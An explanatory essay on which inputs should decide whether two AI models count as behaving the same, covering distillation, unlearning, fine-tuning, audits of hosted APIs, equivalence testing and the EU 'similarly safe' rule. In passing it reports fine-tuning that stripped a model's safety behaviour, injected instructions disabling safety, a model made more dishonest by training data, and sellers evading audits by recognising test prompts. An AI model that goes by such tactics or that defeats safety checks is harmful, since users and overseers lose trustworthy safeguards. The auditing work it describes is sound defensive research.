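# Which inputs should decide whether two AI models behave the same

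## What it means to say that two models behave the same

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers often make new models from old ones. They train a small model to imitate a large one, compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower body of text), or try to remove something a model learned. Companies also rent out models that customers can reach only through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. When people want to know whether two of these models behave the same, they usually run both on some inputs and compare the results.

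Evaluators can't run two models on every possible text, so they have to choose which inputs to test. Two careful evaluators who choose different inputs can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

### The four parts of a claim of sameness

For the purpose of comparing behaviour, a model is a conditional probability distribution. P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y, which may be a single word or a whole reply, in response to input x. P(·|x) is the distribution over all possible outputs for that input. P is the reference model, and Q is the candidate model being compared with it. The settings for choosing words count as part of the model, because the same network gives one distribution when it always returns its most probable word and another when it draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

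A claim that Q behaves like P has four parts, and nobody can check it until all four are in place. It needs a reference distribution π, which fixes the inputs and how often each one occurs. It needs a divergence d, a number for how far apart the two models' outputs are on one input. It needs a tolerance, the largest divergence that still counts as the same, and a decision rule that turns a finite set of measurements into a verdict. The distribution and the divergence combine into one quantity:

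D = E_{x∼π} [ d( P(·|x), Q(·|x) ) ]

D is the divergence between the two models, averaged over many inputs drawn from π. An input that π never produces adds nothing to D, whatever the two models do with it.

Three measures of difference recur throughout the literature:

- KL divergence is Σ_y P(y|x) · log( P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ); it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and it has no upper limit.
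- Total variation is ½ · Σ_y | P(y|x) − Q(y|x) |; it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all).
- Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same most likely answer.

If P answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.60 and Q does so with probability 0.45, the total variation is 0.15 and the KL divergence is about 0.045. The two models' most likely answers differ, so this input counts as a miss for top-1 agreement. For longer outputs, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) computes all three measures at each token (a word or fragment of a word), with both models reading the same preceding text, and averages them over the tokens.

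People often leave the tolerance out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

### Four uses, and the mistakes that cost most

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher is the reference model, and the serious mistake is to pass a student that has lost something nobody measured. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, work on students that stay close to their teachers in task accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) but differ in truthfulness or ethical judgement. They suspect that the text used for distillation contains few examples of either. Whether two models behave the same also matters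 when a company suspects that a competitor has distilled its model without permission. A chance resemblance could lead to a false accusation, so *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses a significance test and requires the results from two separate sets of prompts to agree.

Unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training material, the forget set, perhaps because a court or a privacy law requires it. The natural reference is an oracle model, which the developer trains from the start without that material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for comparisons that use retraining as the baseline and state a distance measure and a tolerance. They point out that a model which refuses every question about the forget set may seem to have forgotten it, but an oracle model might well give a sensible or partly correct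 reply, so blanket refusal counts as a difference. Training also involves chance, so the oracle is strictly a distribution of models, and two retrainings will not match exactly. The risk is certifying a removal that did not happen. Yang (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught models invented facts and found that judging unlearning methods by how well they match an oracle on the trained questions can favour methods that still retain knowledge on held-out questions.

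When a model has been fine-tuned, it is compared with the model before fine-tuning, and the claim that the two behave the same covers everything the new training was not supposed to change. The more harmful error is to miss a side effect. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues cite business-skills data that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that was found after release to have made the model more dishonest. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests against one safety-trained model from zero to 85.7%, while useful skills declined much less. It is hard to know where to look for such effects. When Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict what behaviour a dataset would induce, the researchers were right in 63% of trials,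 compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Audits of hosted models compare what a seller delivers with the official model, either its published weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) or the developer's own API. A buyer who misses a substitution may get much less accurate answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that services sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by three unofficial resellers answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through the official API. In the same study, 11 of the 24 endpoints (model services) checked failed an identity test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) had earlier used a statistical test to flag 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models.

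A false alarm is also harmful, because it can implicate an honest reseller, as *KBF* (2026) notes. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several things that can legitimately vary between honest sellers of the same model, including the randomness setting, repetition penalties and default instructions. The formula has a single P, but an auditor has to compare against a family of acceptable distributions, so the tolerance must be wide enough to include them.

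### From exact copy to equal scores

Two models can also be the same to different degrees. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank these degrees in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, which studies attackers who reconstruct a model by sending it queries.

The strictest standard is an exact copy, with the same architecture and the same weights. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal a strawman, because very different weights can produce identical behaviour and no amount of querying will tell them apart. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying everything that enters such a unit by ten and dividing its output by ten doesn't change what the network computes. For example, 3·max(0, 2x) equals 0.3·max(0, 20x). The network also computes the same function if the units within a layer are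 reordered along with their connections (ten units allow 3,628,800 orderings), or if a dead unit that never contributes to the output is added. Requiring identical weights would therefore reject models that nobody could distinguish by using them. Two models with identical weights can also behave differently if their hosts run them with different settings.

The next strictest standard is functional equivalence, which requires two models to give identical outputs on every possible input. It is the strictest standard that concerns behaviour alone, and there is no general efficient way to test for it, even with access to both models' weights.

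Fidelity measures how closely the candidate reproduces the reference model's outputs, including its mistakes, on inputs from a stated distribution. Jagielski and colleagues define it as the probability that the two models' outputs count as similar on an input drawn from that distribution, which is chosen to suit the purpose. Someone who wants a working copy would use ordinary data, while an attacker looking for inputs that fool the original would care more about slightly altered data. A functionally equivalent model has perfect fidelity on every distribution and under every notion of similarity, but perfect fidelity on one distribution doesn't show how closely the models match on inputs outside it.

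The weakest standard is equal task accuracy, which means that the candidate answers correctly about as often as the reference model, though not necessarily on the same questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models still differed in which questions they answered correctly. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that compression turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, so the score hardly changes.

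Agreement can also mislead in the other direction. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) show this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of questions, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, though neither copied the other. To separate copying from competence, Stanton and colleagues also measure how well the teacher agrees with a student of a different, independently trained teacher. They found that distilled students often diverge from their teachers even when both have the same architecture and a perfect copy is therefore possible. Sometimes the student scored higher than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not do.

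### One pair of models, two verdicts

Of these four standards, only fidelity is both measurable and about the behaviour of a particular reference model. It is also the only one that requires someone to choose π. A small calculation shows how much can depend on that choice.

Suppose two models differ by 0.001 in total variation on prompts in common languages and by 0.9 on prompts in one rare language, and the tolerance is 0.01. If the rare language makes up a share w of the prompts, then

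D = (1 − w) · 0.001 + w · 0.9 = 0.001 + 0.899·w

which reaches the tolerance when w is 0.009 / 0.899, or almost exactly 1%.

| Share of prompts in the rare language | D | Verdict at tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0019 | same |
| 1% | 0.00999 | same, barely |
| 5% | 0.046 | different |
| 100% | 0.9 | different |

The models are identical in every row. A company that averages over its worldwide traffic might be in the top row, and a school that teaches in the rare language is in the bottom row.

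A stricter tolerance is a limited remedy because an average like D can't distinguish a tiny difference on every prompt from a huge one on a small share of prompts. At a share of 0.01%, D is about 0.0011. A tolerance low enough to fail that pair would also fail two models that differ by 0.0011 on every prompt, which probably no user would notice.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

The table takes D as known. In practice an auditor estimates it from a sample, and the decision rule starts to matter.

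The usual significance test starts from the hypothesis that there is no difference and measures the evidence against it. When the evidence is weak, people tend to conclude that the two things are the same. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that this is a mistake because a non-significant result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference. The test may have lacked power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. An auditor who tries only five prompts will judge nearly every pair of models to be the same. With an enormous sample, however, the test will detect differences far too small to matter.

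Knopov and Shvai (2026) write in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that an equivalence test "inverts the burden of proof". The method comes from drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The tester first fixes a margin m and starts from the hypothesis that the true difference Δ is at least that large in one direction or the other. The tester then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one of Δ ≤ −m and one of Δ ≥ m, and may declare equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected. At the usual 5% error level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie entirely between −m and m. A divergence such as D cannot fall below zero, so it needs only the upper test, which checks whether D is demonstrably below the tolerance.

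Too little data now counts against the claim of sameness, and the amount needed can be large. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 percentage points apart, but they differed in correctness on 17.66% of the problems. To certify equivalence within 2 points, with an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero, Singh calculates a need for

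(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 2,730 problems.

This is probably too few problems. When the true difference is zero, either of the two one-sided tests can fail by bad luck, so the formula Lakens gives splits the permitted 20% chance of failure between them. That replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the number of problems required to about 3,780. With 2,730 problems, the chance of success would be nearer 60%.

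When the comparison is between training procedures, such as an unlearning method and retraining, the number of training runs also limits the test. Knopov and Shvai re-examined an experiment in which two training methods came within 0.006 of each other on a 0-to-1 detection score. With two runs per method, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed to establish that the methods were equivalent. In simulations fitted to those runs, the test succeeded only about 3% of the time. It would have needed twelve runs per method for an 80% chance of success, even if the methods were exactly equal.

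Each kind of test strictly limits how often one kind of mistake happens. A difference test limits how often an auditor accuses an honest seller, so it suits a hosted-model audit meant to support an accusation. An equivalence test limits how often an auditor certifies unsound unlearning. It seems right to choose the test that limits the more harmful mistake, though in a hosted-model audit this still serves the seller better than the customer who wants assurance.

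Neither test helps to choose π, and there are three main views on that choice. The first is that the inputs should come from actual use, so the rare language counts in proportion to its speakers' share of the prompts. The second is that the worst input decides, so the 0.9 is enough to defeat the claim however small that share is. The third is that no set of inputs is enough, because the auditor in the example found the 0.9 only by thinking to try that language. Proof or experiment can address some of the disagreement: whether models that match on some inputs tend to match on others, how much the verdict depends on the divergence, and whether a test of practical size can rule out a difference that is rare or deliberately hidden.

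## The view that inputs should come from actual use

People who ask whether two models behave the same usually have a task in mind. A hospital that uses a model to summarise discharge letters needs a replacement that summarises them in the same way, and it is unaffected if the two models play chess differently. On this view, π should be the mix of inputs that the user actually sends, so differences that never appear in use don't matter.

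One mathematical reason to use inputs from actual use is that the measured divergence then limits how much value users can lose by switching models. If each reply is worth between 0 and B to the user, and the divergence is total variation, replacing the reference model with the candidate model lowers the average value of a reply by at most B × D. For example, if the best and worst possible summaries differ in value by $10, and D is 0.002 on the hospital's own letters, the switch costs the hospital at most two cents a letter on average. This limit holds only if π is the hospital's real mix of letters, so a D of 0.002 measured on school exam questions would not limit the hospital's loss. The guarantee is also weak when a single bad summary could kill somebody, because B is then very large.

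### Testing a hosted model on the customer's own prompts

Gao and colleagues apply this reasoning to hosted models. They criticise audits that rely on short-answer benchmarks, because the questions may look nothing like a customer's work. Such audits also tend to check only the model's most probable answer, while many customers sample answers at random. Model Equality Testing lets customers run the audit on their own task.

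The customer first writes down π, a list of prompts from the task and how often each should occur. They then draw prompts from π and collect replies to them from the seller's API and from a trusted copy of the reference model, using the same settings for choosing words. Finally, they decide whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model.

Counting identical replies won't settle this, because two long replies to the same prompt rarely match word for word even when one model wrote both. Gao and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only a score for how similar two replies are. The function that gives this score is the kernel. Theirs comes from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. It lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Then

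MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two API replies) − 2 × (average similarity of one reply from each)

Suppose two reference replies match at 24% of positions on average, two API replies at 28%, and a reference reply and an API reply at 18%. The MMD is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.16. If one distribution had produced all the replies, the three averages would be equal apart from sampling noise, and the MMD would be close to zero.

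To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, the customer draws both samples from the reference model, computes the MMD, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these results at least as large as the one from the real comparison. If 12 of the 1,000 are that large, the p-value is 0.012, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the customer concludes that the API is serving something other than the reference model. Since the kernel compares only replies to the same prompt, and the prompts in these experiments are equally likely, the MMD is proportional to the average discrepancy per prompt. It is therefore a version of D, although this kernel can miss some differences altogether.

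In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared five open models with copies that they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that the text carries a hidden statistical mark). For π, they used 25 Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, each 100 characters long, which the models had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With about 10 replies per prompt from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It had much less power against fp16, a format that stores each number in the network in 16 bits instead of 32. This is hardly a defect for customers, because fp16 is a commonly accepted way to run a model. When Gao and colleagues audited real sellers, they treated both the 16-bit and 32-bit formats as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed significantly from those produced in each format.

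That audit, in the summer of 2024, is the one that flagged 11 of 31 endpoints. All four Llama models got the Wikipedia scraps, and the two smaller ones also got 20 programming problems and 20 general chat instructions. The Wikipedia prompts alone would have flagged eight endpoints. The other three passed on Wikipedia text and failed on something else:

| Endpoint | Wikipedia text | Programming | Chat |
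|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, Llama-3 8B | pass | pass | fail |
| Groq, Llama-3.1 8B | pass | fail | pass |
| Fireworks, Llama-3.1 8B | pass | fail | fail |

Customers who wanted a chatbot and customers who wanted a programming assistant would have reached opposite verdicts about Groq's endpoint, and each verdict could have been right for its own purpose. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so customers have little reason to rely on someone else's choice of prompts. However, a pass may only mean that the test lacked the power to detect a difference. Replies to the programming and chat prompts could also run to 250 tokens, which may have made differences easier to detect. Not all the differences were subtle. By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

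A customer's own prompts might still be too narrow to catch changes in how the model handles other tasks. To test this, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and then tested it on the Wikipedia excerpts. The test detected the fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the data, which took 42 training steps. This helps a customer who wants to know whether a seller has altered the model at all, but it is less useful for learning what the alteration did, because a result on Wikipedia text doesn't show how much the model's ability to write code has changed.

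### Ordinary questions as a disguise

A dishonest seller who can recognise an auditor's questions can send them to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that Model Equality Testing is vulnerable to this because its prompts are unusual enough for a seller to detect. Their test sends each prompt to the API only once, where Model Equality Testing sends it about ten times, and takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. These prompts represent what users want and make the audit look like ordinary traffic.

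One API reply per prompt is enough because the auditor has a copy of the reference model and can generate many replies from it (100 per prompt in the experiments). For each token in a reply, the auditor looks up its rank in the reference model's list of probable next tokens, where 1 is the most probable. The reply's score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks, so a high score means the reply contains many tokens the reference model would rarely produce. The auditor then compares the API reply's score with those of the 100 reference replies. If it is higher than 37 of them, the API reply's percentile is 0.37.

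When the API serves the genuine model, each prompt's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about ten of every 100 percentiles should land in each tenth of the range. If 30 land in the top tenth, the API is probably not serving the genuine model. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of uniformity, turns the mismatch into a p-value.

Zhu and colleagues allowed their rank-based test and MMD 100 API replies each. They simulated a seller who answers some fraction of the questions with an altered model, and averaged each test's power over all fractions from zero to one. A test that caught every substitution, however rare, would score close to 1. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the seller had secretly added instructions meant to disable a model's safety behaviour. It scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against 4-bit compressed versions of three models,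 ahead of MMD each time. Against 8-bit versions of two of those models, Gemma and Mistral, it scored about 0.05, no better than its false alarm rate.

The score for 4-bit Gemma also depended on the questions. It was 0.39 on WildChat, 0.30 on mathematics problems and 0.14 on programming tasks. An auditor who cares only about programming would therefore be more likely to catch this substitution with general chat than with programming questions. Perhaps the compressed model differs less from the original on code, in which case the substitution would harm a programmer less. Even so, the inputs that best expose a substitution can differ from those a customer cares about. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a seller who knows exactly how it works.

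A stricter check is possible if the seller cooperates. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the seller and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices. More than 98% of an honest seller's tokens then match the auditor's, and the rest differ because machines round numbers differently. The method separated 4-bit versions from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An auditor can apply it to real conversations after they happen, so π can be a random sample of real traffic.

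### Allowing for differences that do not matter

The tests by Gao and Zhu both start from the hypothesis that two models are identical, but users rarely need models to be identical. When Zhu and colleagues audited real sellers, MMD flagged the version of Mistral hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. The cause was a missing space at the beginning of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the model in about 21% of trials.

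Richter, He and colleagues (2025) build a tolerance into the test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A program scores every reply from both models for one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity or translation quality, and the test compares the two distributions of scores. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is no larger than ε, a tolerance chosen by the auditor, so a rejection means that the behaviour has shifted by more than the auditor will accept. The auditor can keep running the test as new replies come in while still controlling the rate of false alarms. Richter and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to detect meaningful changes.

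Under this test, two models that phrase everything differently can still count as the same if their scores have similar distributions. The test suits a customer who knows which behaviour matters, but it misses any change that the score doesn't reflect. Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't establish that the models behave the same.

### How one developer checks the companies that host its model

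Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies (vendors) sell access to them. In 2025 Moonshot AI released public tests that compare these vendors with its own API. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the tests were meant to let customers choose a vendor by performance and not only by cost and speed.

The tests began with tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to run other software, such as a database search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* attributes this focus to significant differences the company had observed between vendors in tool calling, which customers who shop for low prices and quick replies could easily overlook. Even small error rates matter because an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, may make dozens of calls in a row. If each call has a 1% chance of failing, about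 39% of tasks with 50 calls will contain at least one failure.

EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, an adaptation of the same check, shows how it works. The evaluator sends a vendor the official set of recorded conversations, each with a list of available tools, and notes whether the vendor's model makes a tool call. The evaluator then compares these decisions with the official API's by means of the F1 score:

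F1 = 2 × (prompts on which both make a call) / (calls by the official API + calls by the vendor)

A separate measure checks whether the calls have the correct format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reproduces results in which the official API made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 replies, all in the correct format. If a vendor also made 1,286 calls, with only 900 of them on the same prompts, the totals would match but the F1 would be 0.70.

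Karvonen and colleagues report scores about that low for some real vendors, whose tool calling was only 61–72% similar to the reference. These scores need a baseline, because the test draws replies at random and even the official API would not match itself perfectly. For instance, Moonshot's faster official service made 1,301 calls, while the standard one made 1,286. Vendors can also score low without committing fraud. When an engineer first ran the model on vLLM, an open-source program for hosting models, the results were also very different from the official ones.

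In 2026, alongside its Kimi K2.6 model, the company released a broader verifier, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes. Users had kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Many of these came from wrong settings for randomness, but the company also found widespread gaps between third-party services and its own. The new verifier first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, and then runs five sets of tests:

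- OCRBench, a five-minute check that the model can read text in images.
- MMMU Pro, which covers a wider range of images and exposes faults in the way a vendor prepares them.
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose long solutions expose memory faults and damage from compression that short tests hide.
- The earlier tool-call check.
- SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks that an agent carries out from beginning to end.

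Vendors can compare their results with the official API's scores, which are 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025. Running everything takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

Moonshot's choice of inputs is quite far from a sample of actual use. Few customers send competition mathematics to a model, and Moonshot chose it because it brings out faults. The choice serves customers indirectly, since some of those faults would also affect other long tasks, and it probably finds them with far fewer prompts than a sample of traffic would need. But customers can't tell from the results how much the faults would affect their own work. A vendor that scores three points lower on AIME 2025 may be much worse at that work or no worse at all. The mathematics and image tests also measure accuracy rather than fidelity.

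### Three faults that users noticed first

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's hosting lowered the quality of replies from its Claude models. The company described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers. Around 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a user affected once was likely to be affected again. Another fault occasionally gave high probability to words that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters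 appeared in answers to English questions. The remaining fault, which Karvonen and colleagues cite as a reason to verify hosted models, sometimes prevented a model from choosing its most probable next word.

Anthropic wrote that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores the final answer may show little. The reports were also confusing because symptoms varied between platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems customers use.

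The episode is good evidence for the view that inputs should come from actual use, since people doing ordinary work noticed what the company's chosen tests had missed. But it also suggests that a single average over actual use can hide a serious problem. If a misrouted reply differed from a normal one by 0.5 in total variation, and all other replies were unaffected, then the average difference D was 0.004 when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, which would pass at a tolerance of 0.01. On the same assumptions, D was 0.08 in the worst hour, which would fail.

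The routing fault also shows that text alone may not be enough to define an input. The wording of the affected requests was ordinary, and an evaluator who sent the same words to an unaffected server would have found nothing wrong. For a hosted model, π has to cover times and servers as well as prompts.

### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

Regulators compare models for another purpose, to avoid demanding a full set of safety tests for every release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

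The code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lets a company treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another. The comparison concerns one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons or large cyber-attacks, and the model must meet three conditions:

1. After the required search for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which the harm could come about, compared with the reference model.
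2. The model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in such things as architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safety measures that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

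The reference model must also qualify. Either it was on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report. The company must know enough about the model, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses this status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment steps it skipped.

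These conditions make the reference distribution a set of benchmark questions, which the company supplements with the scenarios it can foresee and the differences it knows about. Another copy of the chapter, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls more specifically for benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities. Actual use affects the inputs only indirectly, through the chapter's rules for evaluations in a full risk assessment, which require testers to match the context in which they expect people to use the model and the skill of the people who might misuse it.

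The second condition checks only whether a model scores higher than the reference model, so a model that scored no higher would meet it even if it answered every benchmark question differently. The rule sets no numerical tolerance and calls only for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. The third condition depends on what the company knows or has grounds to suspect, so a fine-tuned model that had become more willing to help with an attack, without becoming more capable, could pass if nobody had looked for the change.

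A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer needn't publish a summary of its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safety measures to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. A model exempted in this way hasn't had the full assessment, so it apparently can't become the reference model for the next release. Otherwise, a company could move far from the model it originally tested through a series of changes that were each small enough to pass.

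### Usage that changes, small groups and private prompts

Usage changes, so a verdict based on last year's prompts may not hold for this year's. If D is measured with total variation, then when usage moves from π to a new distribution π′, D changes by at most the total variation between π and π′. This limit is loose. If D was 0.002 and usage has shifted by 0.05, the new D could be as high as 0.052, more than five times a tolerance of 0.01. KL divergence has no upper limit, so it offers no comparable guarantee.

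The obvious remedy is to repeat the test, which is feasible at less than a dollar per audit. The European code takes the same approach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company must redo its full risk assessment when the way people use the model, or build it into other products, has changed substantially or is about to do so.

Repetition doesn't help with changes that the candidate model itself causes. In a long conversation, each reply becomes part of the next input, so two models that start with slightly different replies soon face different inputs. A check that replays recorded conversations, as the Kimi tool-call check does, can't test how a vendor's model behaves after its own mistakes. That requires an on-policy test, in which the candidate model helps produce the conversations it is judged on. Moonshot's programming tasks are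 on-policy, but they cost more to run.

Testing on actual use doesn't have to mean pooling everybody's use together. A school that teaches in a rare language can run the test on its own prompts, and the worldwide average is then irrelevant to it. This answers the complaint about averages for customers who test on their own behalf. A seller who wants to promise all customers that nothing has changed has a much harder task, because D must be within the tolerance for every group. With 250 replies per group, 100 groups need 25,000 replies. Even if the models are identical, a test with a 5% error rate will flag about five of those groups. The seller can prevent this with a stricter threshold, as Gao and colleagues did when they combined their three sets of prompts, but that lowers the test's power. Somebody also has to name the groups beforehand, and no list of languages or professions would have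 picked out the people whose messages went to the wrong Claude servers.

Privacy is a practical obstacle to using real inputs more than an objection in principle. The best evidence about use is in customers' conversations, which companies often aren't allowed to read, as Anthropic found. Public collections like WildChat are a substitute, but people who let researchers record their chats may not resemble a bank's clients. The European code lists privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor a model after release. Customers can avoid the problem by testing on their own prompts, as long as they can run the reference model themselves. A hospital that rents an open-weight model can run this test without showing its letters to anyone new. If the model is closed, the hospital has to send the letters to the developer's official API as well as to the reseller.

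## The view that sameness should be judged on the worst input

Suppose a hospital's new model matches the old one on every discharge letter except one in ten million, where it recommends a lethal dose. D, measured with total variation, is at most 0.0000001 on the hospital's letters, so the new model passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If hospitals around the world use it for 100 million letters a year, about ten will recommend a lethal dose.

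Users will probably hit a bad input by accident only if there is enough traffic, but someone who learns which wording triggers the behaviour can send it every time. The wording's share of last month's prompts then doesn't predict how often it will be sent. For instance, few ordinary users ask for help with an attack, so an average over their prompts would barely change if fine-tuning made a model comply with most harmful requests.

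On this view, a maximum should replace the average:

M = max_{x∈X} d( P(·|x), Q(·|x) )

Here X is a set of inputs, and it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. An average can't exceed its largest term, so if M is within the tolerance, D is within it for every reference distribution on X, including one that an opponent picks. If M is above the tolerance, so is D for at least one reference distribution, the one that always gives the worst input. So judging two models on the worst input means requiring them to match under every π. Somebody still has to choose X, and when X contains every possible input and the tolerance is zero, the requirement becomes functional equivalence.

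An engineer can apply this view by trying to prove that M is small, or by searching for an input on which the models differ a lot. A search can show that the models differ on X, but only a proof can show that they behave the same.

### Equivalence over a region of inputs

Many of these proofs concern small networks that control something dangerous. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 units and takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

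An engineer may prune such a network, which means removing some of its units to make it smaller and faster. The pruned network is then the candidate model. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two standard definitions of equivalence between a reference network f₁ and a candidate network f₂ on a region X:

- ε-equivalence: ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, so the outputs never differ by as much as ε.
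- Top-1 equivalence: for every x in X, both networks give their highest score to the same answer.

Neither definition implies the other. If f₁ scores two answers 0.51 and 0.49, and f₂ scores them 0.49 and 0.51, no score differs by more than 0.02, but the networks choose different answers. If f₁ scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and f₂ scores them 0.6 and 0.4, the networks choose the same answer although their scores differ by 0.3. Teuber and colleagues found real pairs of networks that were equivalent under one definition but not the other.

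The region is often a box around a known input. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, it might contain every picture made by changing each of an image's 784 pixels by up to three units in either direction. Even if pixels take only whole-number values, that is 7⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or more than 10⁶⁶², which is too many to test one at a time.

### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

A verifier is a program that calculates limits on what a network can output over a whole region of inputs. Comparing two networks by bounding each one separately and subtracting gives very loose limits on how much their outputs differ.

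In a simple example, two networks receive the same input x, which lies between 0 and 10. The reference network multiplies x by 1 in its first layer and by 3 in its second. The candidate network multiplies it by 0.98 and then by 2.9. The reference network's output lies between 0 and 30, and the candidate's lies between 0 and 28.42. Subtracting the candidate's range from the reference's shows only that the difference lies between −28.42 and 30. This calculation allows x to be 10 in one network and 0 in the other, even though both receive the same x.

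Differential verification follows both networks together and keeps a bound on the difference itself. At each layer, with weights w₁ and w₂ and constants b₁ and b₂,

new difference = w₁ × (old difference) + (w₁ − w₂) × (candidate's value) + (b₁ − b₂)

After the first layer, the difference is 0.02x, which is at most 0.2. After the second layer, it is at most 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 1.58. This bound is also the true maximum, and it is enough to prove ε-equivalence for ε = 2.

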